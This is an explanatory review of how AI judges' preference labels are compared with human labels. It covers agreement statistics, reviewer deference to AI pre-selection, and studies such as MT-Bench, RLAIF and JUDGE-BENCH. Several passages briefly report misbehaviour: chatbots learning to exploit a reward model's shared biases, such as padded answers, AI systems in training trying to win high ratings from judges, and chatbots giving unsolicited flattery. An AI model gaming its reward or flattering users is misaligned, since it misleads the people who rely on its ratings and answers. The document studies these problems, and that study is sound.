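# Agreement between AI and human preference labels, and how human reviewers respond to AI pre-selection

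## How agreement and deference are measured

AI systems now often compare, score or filter material before a person looks at it, including pairs of chatbot answers, conference papers, mathematical proofs and grant applications. Researchers who study this practice want to know how closely the AI's judgements match people's, and whether people who review the material afterwards follow the AI or judge for themselves. These questions are hard to study together because once a reviewer has seen the AI's verdict, that reviewer's label is no longer independent evidence of whether the AI agrees with people.

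### Preference labels and AI judges

A preference label records which of two or more outputs a human or AI rater judged better. Most commonly, the rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one answer. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while others use an even number of points, which rules out ties. Even when raters use these finer scales, developers often reduce the result to a choice between A and B before training on it, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers can also have raters score each output separately, say from 1 to 5, and derive the preference from the scores.

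A preference label is relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. It only has to be better than the other answer, so a rater who sees two wrong answers can still provide a useful label by picking the less wrong one. Preferences therefore usually have no answer key, and one rater's labels can only be checked against another's.

Developers use these labels for training and evaluation. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore gather many comparisons, train a second model (the reward model) to predict which output people would pick, and then adjust the chatbot so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. For evaluation, developers tally the labels over enough prompts to show which of two systems people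 prefer. The public website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects such votes from any visitor.

Human labels are expensive. Lambert describes contracts worth hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, under which specialist vendors deliver the data in weekly batches. An AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to compare or score outputs, does the same job for far less money. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) also notes that people have trouble evaluating outputs on tasks where AI systems outperform them.

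Some AI judges replace people, either by scoring outputs in an evaluation or by producing training labels, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Others filter or annotate material before human reviewers read it. In both roles, the human label usually remains the standard for comparison. Lambert notes that AI judges have made it cheap to score outputs at scale, but the benchmarks and reference labels still have to come from people.

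### Percent agreement, and how much of it is luck

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it "exact match" and use a common variant that excludes items whose human label is a tie. Excluding ties can change the figure considerably. Suppose people label 20 of 100 pairs as ties, and an AI judge that never uses the tie option matches them on 64 of the other 80. Its agreement is 64% over all the pairs and 80% with the ties excluded. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know whether ties were counted.

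Luck is the larger problem. A judge that flips a coin will agree with people on about half of all two-way comparisons. Measures of chance-corrected agreement take this part out, and the best known of them is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' rates for each label and adding the products. The numerator of kappa is observed agreement minus expected agreement, and the denominator is 1 minus expected agreement, which is the most the raters could improve on chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than they would by chance.

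For example, two raters might label 100 items and agree on 80. If both choose each of two options half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If the options are "pass" and "fail" and both raters choose "pass" 90% of the time, but still agree on 80 items, expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa falls to −0.02 / 0.18, about −0.11.

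A negative score for 80% agreement looks like a quirk of the formula until one fills in the counts. Only one arrangement fits:

| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: pass | 80 | 10 |
| Rater 1: fail | 10 | 0 |

Each rater fails ten items, but they never fail the same one, so their 80% agreement consists entirely of items both passed. If the purpose was to find items that deserve to fail, kappa is the better guide, and "80% agreement" is close to misleading.

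Kappa can also mislead when one label is very rare. If two raters each fail one item in 100 and it is the same item, kappa is 1. If they fail different items, they still agree on 98 of the 100, but expected agreement is 98.02%, so kappa drops to about −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for software coding agents, describes this problem, which statisticians call the prevalence paradox. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement next to the chance-corrected figures, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects real disagreement or just the rarity of a label. That seems the right practice whenever most items get the same label.

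Two-way preference labels mostly avoid this problem. When the answers appear in random order, raters choose the one labelled A about half the time, and if even one rater does so, the agreement expected by chance is 50%. Kappa then equals twice the observed agreement minus one, so 75% agreement gives 0.5 and 90% gives 0.8. Adding a "tie" option lowers chance agreement. It falls to a third if both raters use all three labels equally often, and 80% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.7.

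Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it also allows more than two raters, handles items that some raters skipped, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents for dementia care, uses this weighting for preference labels. It places "tie" between the two directional choices, so "A better" against "tie" counts as a smaller disagreement than "A better" against "B better". Basic kappa counts both disagreements equally. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha and kappa are close but not identical, because alpha estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels.

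An AI judge's agreement score is hard to interpret on its own, because people also disagree with each other, and on close calls they disagree a lot. The usual standard for comparison is the level of agreement among people on the same items. In *EUDAIMONIA*, a benchmark of harmful social behaviour in chatbots, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have two people and the AI judge label the same responses, so that the judge's agreement with a person can be compared with the two people's agreement with each other. Both figures have to come from the same items, because otherwise one may be higher only because its items were easier. Both also have to use the same kind of human label, since a panel's majority vote is a steadier target than one person's label.

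Papers also describe kappa values with adjectives such as "moderate" or "substantial". These come from a convention that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which "substantial" covers 0.61 to 0.80. The cut-offs are arbitrary and do not show whether a judge is good enough for a particular job.

Agreement also differs from accuracy, because two raters can make the same mistake. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that when the correct answers are known, an AI judge should be scored against them, without correcting for chance. That advice suits proofs, which are either valid or invalid, but not judgments about which of two poems is nicer.

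### Four places for an AI ahead of the reviewer

Pre-selection is any step in which an AI decides or suggests what human reviewers see, in what order, or with what recommendation. It takes four main forms, and for each one it helps to ask which of the AI's mistakes a reviewer can still catch.

The bluntest form of AI pre-selection is to remove candidates before people review them. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes a filter of this type, in which an AI discards noisy pairs of answers and people label the rest. Reviewers can reject a bad candidate that the AI kept, but they can't restore a good one that it discarded, because they never see it. To find out how often this happens, someone has to read a sample of the discards.

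Ranking restricts reviewers less than removal does, at least in principle. The AI puts the candidates in order and reviewers start at the top. A reviewer who distrusts the order can open number 80, but one with time for only twenty will not. A shortlist formalizes this limit by including only a subset of the candidates, often as many as people have time to read. Reviewers can reorder the shortlist, but they can correct its omissions only if the system lets them look at the rest. If it does not, the omitted candidates are effectively removed.

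An AI can also show reviewers every item with a suggested verdict attached, such as a label, a score or a recommendation, perhaps with reasons. Reviewers can overrule any verdict, so in principle they can correct any of the AI's errors. But their unaided opinions remain unknown unless the system records them before revealing the AI's verdict.

Under confidence-based routing, the organisation accepts the AI's label when the AI's confidence is high and sends the other items to human reviewers. Reviewers never see the AI's confident mistakes, so they cannot correct them. The method therefore depends on the confidence score being low where the AI is wrong. Reviewers are also left with the hard cases, so their agreement with the AI on those cases is a poor guide to agreement on the full set.

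Real systems mix these forms, for example by filtering items and then suggesting a verdict on those that remain. Every item that survives the filter has the same AI label, "pass". If reviewers then pass 70% of the survivors, observed agreement is 70%, and expected agreement is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3, also 70%. Kappa is therefore zero, as it would be for any other share below 100%. Reviewing only the survivors cannot establish whether the AI and the reviewers agree, however carefully the reviewers work.

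### Deference, over-reliance and under-reliance

A reviewer defers to the AI when they adopt its verdict but would have judged otherwise alone. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) express this as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own. This probability is undefined when the two answers match. In that case, the final verdict is the same whether the person ignored the AI or copied its answer without checking it.

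Before there was research on how people rely on AI, psychologists used the same basic experiment to study how people take advice from other people. They called it the judge-advisor framework, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the current work on AI back to it. The name can be confusing, because the "judge" is the human who decides and the "advisor" is the AI.

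Deference can be good or bad, depending on who was right. Over-reliance is deference that makes reviewers less accurate on items the AI gets wrong. Under-reliance is a reviewer's failure to use the AI's verdict on items it gets right. For a yes-or-no question on which reviewer and AI start out apart, there are four possible outcomes, listed here with the terms that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives for them:

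| Reviewer alone | AI | What the reviewer does | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's verdict | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own verdict | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's verdict | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own verdict | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Researchers define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the measures in use, describe an older rule that counts every final verdict matching a wrong AI verdict as over-reliance, even when the reviewer had already made the same mistake alone. The stricter rule behind the table excludes those cases, which is surely better, since the AI did not change the verdict. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the AI's advice with the answer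 the person would have reached without it, regardless of which is correct. This version suits research proposals and essays, where quality is a matter of degree.

Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection to counting over-reliance item by item. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer has no way to spot the exceptions, following it is sensible, but the count still records over-reliance each time the AI is wrong. They prefer to compare how often a reviewer follows the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would follow it given the same information. Following more often than the ideal is over-reliance, and following less often is under-reliance. A reviewer can also follow at the ideal rate but on the wrong occasions, and Guo and colleagues count the resulting loss separately, as a failure to discriminate. The argument is sound, but their method is harder to apply because somebody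 has to work out what the ideal decision-maker would have done, while the item-by-item count needs only an answer key.

All of these definitions depend on what the reviewer would have done alone, so a high rate of agreement with the AI does not by itself show deference. If a reviewer and an AI each get 90% of pass-or-fail decisions right, with unrelated errors, they are both right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of items (the same sum as in the kappa example), even though neither influenced the other. If agreement rises to 91% once reviewers can see the AI's verdict, halving the disagreements, that rise is the sign of deference.

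Researchers can get reviewers' unaided verdicts in two ways, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to calculate deference with each. A researcher can record each reviewer's own decision, then reveal the AI's and count how often those who disagreed with the AI switch to its verdict. Or a separate control group can judge the same items without seeing the AI's verdicts. Suppose the AI's verdict on an application is "fail". If 30% of the control group fail it, and 65% of the reviewers who saw the AI's verdict do, then seeing the verdict raised the share by 35 points out of a possible 70, a rate of one half.

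The first-decision method shows what each person did. But people who have just committed to an answer may be slow to give it up, and few workplaces ask for a written opinion before showing the AI's. Using a control group is closer to ordinary work, but it yields only averages, in which reviewers who move towards the AI's answer can cancel out those who move away from it. When everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI, agreement cannot increase. Berger and colleagues score such items as zero, which lowers the average if there are many of them.

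Comparing reviewers' labels with those they give unaided shows that they moved toward the AI, but testing whether they should have requires items on which the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, a reviewer's agreement with the AI rose from 82% to 91%. That same rise would take the reviewer's accuracy from 90% to 99% if all the switches happened where the AI was right, or down to 81% if they all happened where it was wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a reviewer follows an AI two times out of three and the AI is right two times out of three. The final accuracy can be 100% or 33.3%, depending on when the reviewer follows it.

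Berger and colleagues take the items on which the reviewer and the AI first disagree, and compute separately how often reviewers adopt the AI's verdict when it is right and when it is wrong. A reviewer who adopts 60% of the AI's verdicts in both cases is not telling good advice from bad, but one whose rate falls to 10% when the AI is wrong clearly is.

Over-reliance is hard to measure when an AI system is good, because there are few errors to study. An AI that is right 95% of the time gives ten wrong verdicts in 200, and reviewers would get some of those items wrong unaided. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* suggests deliberately making the advice worse for some items. When the judgments are purely matters of preference, researchers can still measure deference by comparing reviewers' choices with and without the AI's advice, but they can't tell whether it is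 over-reliance because there is no correct answer.

In blind review, human reviewers don't see the AI's scores or reasons. Their labels can be used to measure agreement with the AI, and can be compared with labels that reviewers give after seeing its output. Suppose an AI judge and blind reviewers agree on 80% of two-way comparisons, a kappa of 0.6. If the reviewers saw the AI's choices and adopted them in half of the disagreements, agreement would rise to 90% and kappa to 0.8, even though the AI had not improved. Hiding the score may not be enough to keep a review blind. Reviewers who know that every item has passed an AI filter already know the AI's verdict on each one. Mixing in some of the items that the filter rejected removes that knowledge.

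## AI judges against crowd raters on chatbot answers and summaries

The first large-scale comparisons of AI judges with people used chatbot answers. In early 2023, the standard benchmarks consisted of questions with short answers that a program could check, and their scores barely distinguished a chatbot that people liked from the untuned language model underneath it. Human raters could tell the two apart, but new chatbots were appearing faster than people could rank them.

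### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could replace human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, with ten questions in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs and could pick either answer or declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with 3,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena, which had collected about 30,000 in its first month.

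The headline result was that GPT-4 agreed with human raters over 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans". On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 matched a randomly chosen rater 85% of the time, and two raters matched each other 81% of the time. These figures cover only the pairs of answers on which both parties had a clear preference, which are the easier ones. With ties counted, they fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random guessing among three options. The choice of chatbots also raised agreement. They ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training, so many of the comparisons can't have been close.

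GPT-4 was much less consistent when the answers were similar. To test for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, Zheng and colleagues had the older model GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice. They then showed each AI judge the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Anthropic's Claude-v1, which picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was harsh, since people could not always have told the answers apart either. To reduce the bias in the main experiment, the researchers asked the judge twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times and a tie otherwise.

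Some AI judges also favored longer answers when the extra length added no information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. This doubled the length of each list without adding anything new. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

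The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether judges prefer their own answers. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which order, style and the judge's own authorship affected verdicts, and others in which a judge scored the same input differently across runs.

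On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but reading a wrong solution first misled it. The failures fell to six when it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and to three when it was given a reference solution.

When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgement and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

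Zheng and colleagues read this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It could be, but the experiment can't separate that from plain persuasion. GPT-4 writes fluent reasons for whatever verdict it reaches, and nobody showed the raters equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict. With no answer key for most of the questions, nobody can say how many of the changes would have been improvements either. Had raters changed a third of the votes that disagreed with GPT-4, the 85% agreement would have become about 90%. (Annotators who see the AI's suggestion before giving any answer of their own are a separate case.)

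### Training a model on AI labels

If an AI judge's labels are good enough for ranking chatbots, they might also be good enough for training them. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023. They trained some models on human preference labels (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and others on AI labels (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), then asked people which models they preferred.

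Lee and colleagues' AI labels carry more information than a human vote because they are soft labels, which give each response a score between 0 and 1, rather than hard labels, which record only the winner. They give the labelling model, Google's PaLM 2 Large, a text and two candidate responses in a prompt that ends where the model has to answer "1" or "2" to pick the better one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they take the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. If the model gives 0.45 to "1" and 0.30 to "2", with the rest spread over other words, the label is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 for the first response and 0.4 for the second.

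Lee and colleagues handle position bias much as MT-Bench does. They run every pair in both orders and average the results, so a model that favors whichever answer comes first ends up near 0.5. Having the model write out its reasons before choosing usually raised agreement with people, though only by a point or two. Including worked examples in the prompt mostly didn't help, and with eight of them, agreement on summaries dropped from 77% to 70%.

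The soft labels then train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The difference between two scores, r₁ − r₂, implies a probability that the first response is better:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)], where p is the soft label. The loss is lowest when q equals p, which happens at a score gap of about 0.4 for a label of 0.6 and about 2.9 for a label of 0.95. Training on a hard label always pushes the scores further apart, even when the labelling model gave the two options nearly equal probabilities.

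To measure agreement with people, Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to a choice of one response over the other. With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78% of pairs of summaries, 69% of pairs of replies compared for helpfulness and 72% of pairs compared for harmlessness. Smaller labelling models agreed with people less often. On summaries, the small version of PaLM 2 reached 74% and the extra-small version 63%.

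Lee and colleagues compared the AI's 78% agreement with human raters to an earlier estimate that human raters of the same summary data agree with each other 73–77% of the time, and concluded that the AI does well in absolute terms. But they had kept only the summary pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, and a second person would probably have agreed more often on those pairs too. The human estimate has no such filter, so the comparison overstates the AI's performance relative to humans by an unknown amount.

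The training results are stronger evidence, because people judged both models on the same prompts:

| Human evaluation | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies: preferred to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies: share rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. In direct comparison, people chose the summaries of the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Neither result was distinguishable from an even split. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. They saw no gain from training on both kinds of label instead of human labels alone.

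AI labels that contradict people on three pairs in ten can still train a model that people like as much as one trained on human labels. Each human label is only one rater's opinion, and human-labelled data also contains plenty of disagreement. A reward model fitted to thousands of comparisons averages out random errors, but not errors that all point the same way, such as a preference for padded answers. The trained chatbot will learn to exploit those. The kind of error may therefore matter more for training than the number of errors, and percent agreement measures only the number. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the starting model, and both still outperformed it after Lee and colleagues adjusted for length.

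### Why a majority is easier to match than a person

In both studies, the AI agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, or slightly more. Many studies measure how often the AI agrees with the majority vote of several raters, then compare that with how often two individual raters agree, so a higher figure for the AI often doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person.

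Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each of three raters finds it 75% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. The majority of the three is right 84.4% of the time, more often than any one rater, because all three are right 42.2% of the time (0.75³) and exactly two are right another 42.2% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

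An AI judge exactly as good as one rater would match the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which is 67% of the time (0.75 × 0.844 + 0.25 × 0.156). That is almost five points above the human figure of 62.5%, even though the judge is no better than the human raters. A fourth human rater would also get 67%.

| How often the AI judge is right | Matches one rater | Matches the majority of three |
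|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 64% |
| 75% (as good as a rater) | 62.5% | 67% |
| 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 75% | 84% |

In the top row, a judge that is worse than every rater still agrees with the majority more often than two raters agree with each other (62.5%). A perfect judge matches the majority only 84% of the time, because the majority is wrong on the rest. A bigger panel widens the AI judge's false lead. As the number of raters grows, the majority becomes almost always right, so an AI judge only as accurate as a single human rater approaches 75% agreement with it, while two people still agree 62.5% of the time.

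Measuring the AI and people the same way removes this advantage. Researchers can compare the AI with individual raters, as MT-Bench did, or take each rater out of the panel in turn and measure how well that person matches the majority of the others.

Even a fair comparison can reward shared mistakes. If a confident tone impresses most raters, the majority label will favor confident answers, and an AI judge with the same weakness will score better than one without it. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and AI may look aligned in their results only because similar biases affect both. This is a real concern for chatbots, because their training data includes many human preferences.

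### Three measures of the gap, and what they did to published results

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026), He, Shan and colleagues, a team led from Singapore Management University, reanalysed three published comparisons with this problem in mind. They chose software engineering studies that had released every individual rating. The material is more technical than chatbot conversation, but much of it is summary writing, and the questions put to raters (is this adequate, is it concise, does it explain itself?) are just as subjective.

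The largest data set has 1,163 short summaries of computer code, each scored from 1 to 5 by three people on content, conciseness and fluency. In another, six people scored 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes) from 0 to 4 on how well each explains what changed and why. In the last, nine students rated the readability of 124 snippets of Java. For each data set, He and colleagues used the AI judge that had done best in the original study: GPT-4-turbo for the summaries, GPT-4 for the commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

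They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and compute the distance between people and the AI judge in three ways:

- The raw gap is the raters' agreement with each other minus the judge's agreement with the pooled label, here the median of all the ratings. This is the usual comparison, and it has the flaw in the worked example.
- The matched gap replaces the first term. Each rater in turn leaves the panel, and He and colleagues measure that person's agreement with the median of the others.
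- The pairwise gap uses no pooled label. It is the average agreement between two raters minus the average agreement between the judge and one rater.

A positive gap means that people are ahead. Five of the nine overall comparisons show the range:

| Material and criterion | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Java code, content | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Summaries of Python code, content | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
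| Commit messages, what changed | +0.16 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Code readability | −0.05 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

The sign flips in the last two rows. On the "why" of commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the pooled label, higher than the raters' 0.69 against each other, but a single rater measured against the rest of the panel scores 0.78. On readability, Mistral Large's 0.28 was higher than the raters' 0.23 but lower than the matched figure for people, 0.40. With only 124 readability snippets, neither the matched gap nor the pairwise one is statistically secure. The matched and pairwise gaps favour people in all nine comparisons.

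An overall figure can hide differences between items, so He and colleagues also sorted the items by how far the raters disagreed. All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of commit messages for "what" and 21% for "why", and on nearly half of the messages their scores spanned two points or more.

AI judges have looked superhuman on contested items. On the 200 most contested "why" ratings, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was only 0.40. Comparing a held-out rater with the pooled label instead raises the human figure to 0.57 and cuts GPT-4's lead to 0.06, which is within the noise. In a stricter check, the remaining five raters determined which messages counted as contested and supplied the pooled label for both GPT-4 and the held-out person. People then led by 0.04, also within the noise. One measure, pairwise agreement, still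 gives GPT-4 a small but significant lead of 0.07 on these messages.

The AI's lead on the contested code summaries remained after matching, so it needed a different explanation. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 on the Java summaries and 0.41 on the Python ones, while human agreement was close to zero, a matched gap of −0.43 in both languages. But these summaries were in the contested group because these particular raters disagreed about them, so low human agreement was to be expected.

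If two people judge pairs of answers and we keep only the pairs on which they chose differently, their agreement on those pairs is zero by construction. A third person who has to choose between the same answers must side with one of the two on every pair, so their agreement with the original raters averages 50%. That is 50 points higher than the original raters' agreement with each other, even if the third person is no better at judging.

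He and colleagues ran the real version of this test by putting one of the three human raters in the AI's place and letting the other two decide which summaries counted as contested. The human "judge" showed a lead of 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, larger than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 against the same two raters on the same summaries.

Because these results come from judges from 2023 and 2024, He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The newer models still fell short of human raters. On the content of Java summaries they scored 0.59, 0.49 and 0.52, against 0.58 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.84 for a held-out human rater. On the "why" of commit messages all three scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below GPT-4's 0.75. CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine several AI verdicts per item, were no better overall. Both did well on readability,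 where CodeVisionary scored 0.52 against the human 0.40.

The newer models agree less with the raters, which is surprising given how much better they are at programming. One possible reason is that the prompts came from the original studies, which had picked them to suit the older models. Another is that alpha penalises a judge for using the scale differently, even if it puts the items in the same order. If raters gave every item a 5 and a judge gave every item a 3, alpha would be close to −1. A model that is consistently a point stricter than the raters would therefore look like a poor judge. The newer models may even see faults that the raters missed, which a measure of agreement would not count in their favour. The result does show that a more capable model will not automatically match human ratings more closely.

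He and colleagues also propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, a single score that avoids pooled labels. It measures how much of the distance between random scoring and a human rater the judge closes. If three people all give an item a 5 and random scores would miss by two points on average, a judge that gives it a 4 misses by one point and closes half the distance. Items count for more when people agree on them, and an item that splits the panel 1, 3 and 5 counts for nothing because its raters are further apart than random scores would be. On this scale, GPT-4 reaches 0.75 on "what" and 0.87 on "why", and Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 0.79 and 0.76. Some judges score above 1 on readability, but this is not impressive, because raters agree so little about readability that the human reference is barely better than random.

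### Two judges from 2026, one above the human figure and one below

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates arguments and used AI judges to rank them. To check one of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, they showed 288 online participants pairs of arguments for banning single-use plastics and asked which was more persuasive. Each participant saw ten of the 50 pairs. GPT-5-mini matched the participants' majority choice on 72% of the pairs, while two participants agreed with each other 56% of the time.

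The 16-point lead compares GPT-5-mini's agreement with the majority to individuals' agreement with each other, and the majority is especially stable because nearly 60 people voted on each pair. A fairer human figure is how often a participant sided with the majority, which Bamberger and colleagues put at 65.2%, reducing the lead to about seven points. GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 36 of 50 pairs (72%), and with so few pairs the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. GPT-5-mini may well be better than a typical participant at predicting which argument the crowd prefers, but these data can't establish it.

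Bamberger and colleagues rely more on another statistic. They remove one participant at a time and check whether GPT-5-mini agrees with the remaining participants at least as well as the removed one did. It does so 84.1% of the time. This figure counts ties in the AI's favor, and the AI and the participant tie whenever they make the same choice. The AI therefore loses only when it is in the minority and the participant is in the majority. Participants are in the majority 65.2% of the time, and random choices would be in the minority half the time, so choosing at random would lose about 33% of the comparisons and score about 67%. GPT-5-mini is clearly better than chance, but its 84.1% should be judged against that 67% baseline.

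However, the same figure also shows that GPT-5-mini's misses were mostly on pairs where participants were closely divided. It sided with the minority on 28% of the pairs and lost 15.9% of the contests, so only about 57% of participants were in the majority on the pairs it got "wrong".

For the harmful-behaviour benchmark EUDAIMONIA, Huang and colleagues had pairs of annotators and an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decide whether 90 chatbot replies broke a given rule, such as the one against unsolicited flattery. These are yes-or-no labels on single replies, not preferences between two. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), slightly less often than the annotators agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76). The comparison is fair because both figures use individual annotators' labels rather than a majority vote, but a two-point gap on 90 replies is too small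 to mean much.

In a second round with 180 new replies, 20 for each of nine rules, the judge agreed with annotators 82.2% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time. Agreement varied by rule. On flattery, annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time and the judge agreed with them 70% of the time. On replies that present the chatbot as having feelings, the judge agreed with annotators more often (92.5%) than they agreed with each other (85%). The figures for individual rules are rough because each rests on only 20 replies, but two other AI judges also did badly on flattery, at 65% each. People seem to decide easily whether praise goes beyond what the user's message deserves, while current AI judges do not. Whether an AI judge matches people on this task also depends on the model, since GPT-5.4 agreed with annotators only 71.7% of the time over the whole second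 round.

### Agreement by task and by who the raters are

JUDGE-BENCH is the widest survey of this unevenness. Bavaresco and colleagues tested 11 models from around 2024 on its 20 data sets, which contain more than 70,000 human-labelled items ranging from machine translations to medical questions and telephone conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for yes-or-no and category labels, and with Spearman's correlation for scores. Spearman's correlation compares the order in which two raters rank the items and runs from −1 to 1. Where several people had labelled the same items, they also estimated an upper bound, the agreement between one rater and the pooled label. Because the pool includes that rater's own vote, the bound somewhat overstates human agreement.

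GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged a kappa of only 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50. The averages conceal an enormous spread:

| What GPT-4o judged | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whether summaries are faithful to the source (kappa) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of generated recipes (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries in the NewsRoom set (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
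| Chat replies in the Topical Chat set (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations in the DICES-990 set (kappa) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's ratings of the Topical Chat replies did not follow people's, even though the human raters were fairly consistent with each other, so the difficulty people had with some of these tasks doesn't explain the pattern. No model was best at everything. GPT-4o was best at judging verbosity, while Mistral's open models came closer to people on coherence. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that anyone planning to use an AI judge should first check it against human labels for the particular task.

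AI judges agreed with human raters relatively well on whether an answer followed instructions. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary examples but only 0.58 on adversarial ones, which pair an answer that follows the instruction with one that only looks better. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model, fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Agreement on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will perform once writers, or AI systems in training, try to get high ratings from it.

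Some of the lowest agreement scores are hard to interpret because models often refused to rate toxic or medical material, or gave an explanation instead of a rating. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those responses with random ones, which pushes agreement towards zero. The near-zero scores on medical safety may therefore reflect the models' refusals more than their judgement.

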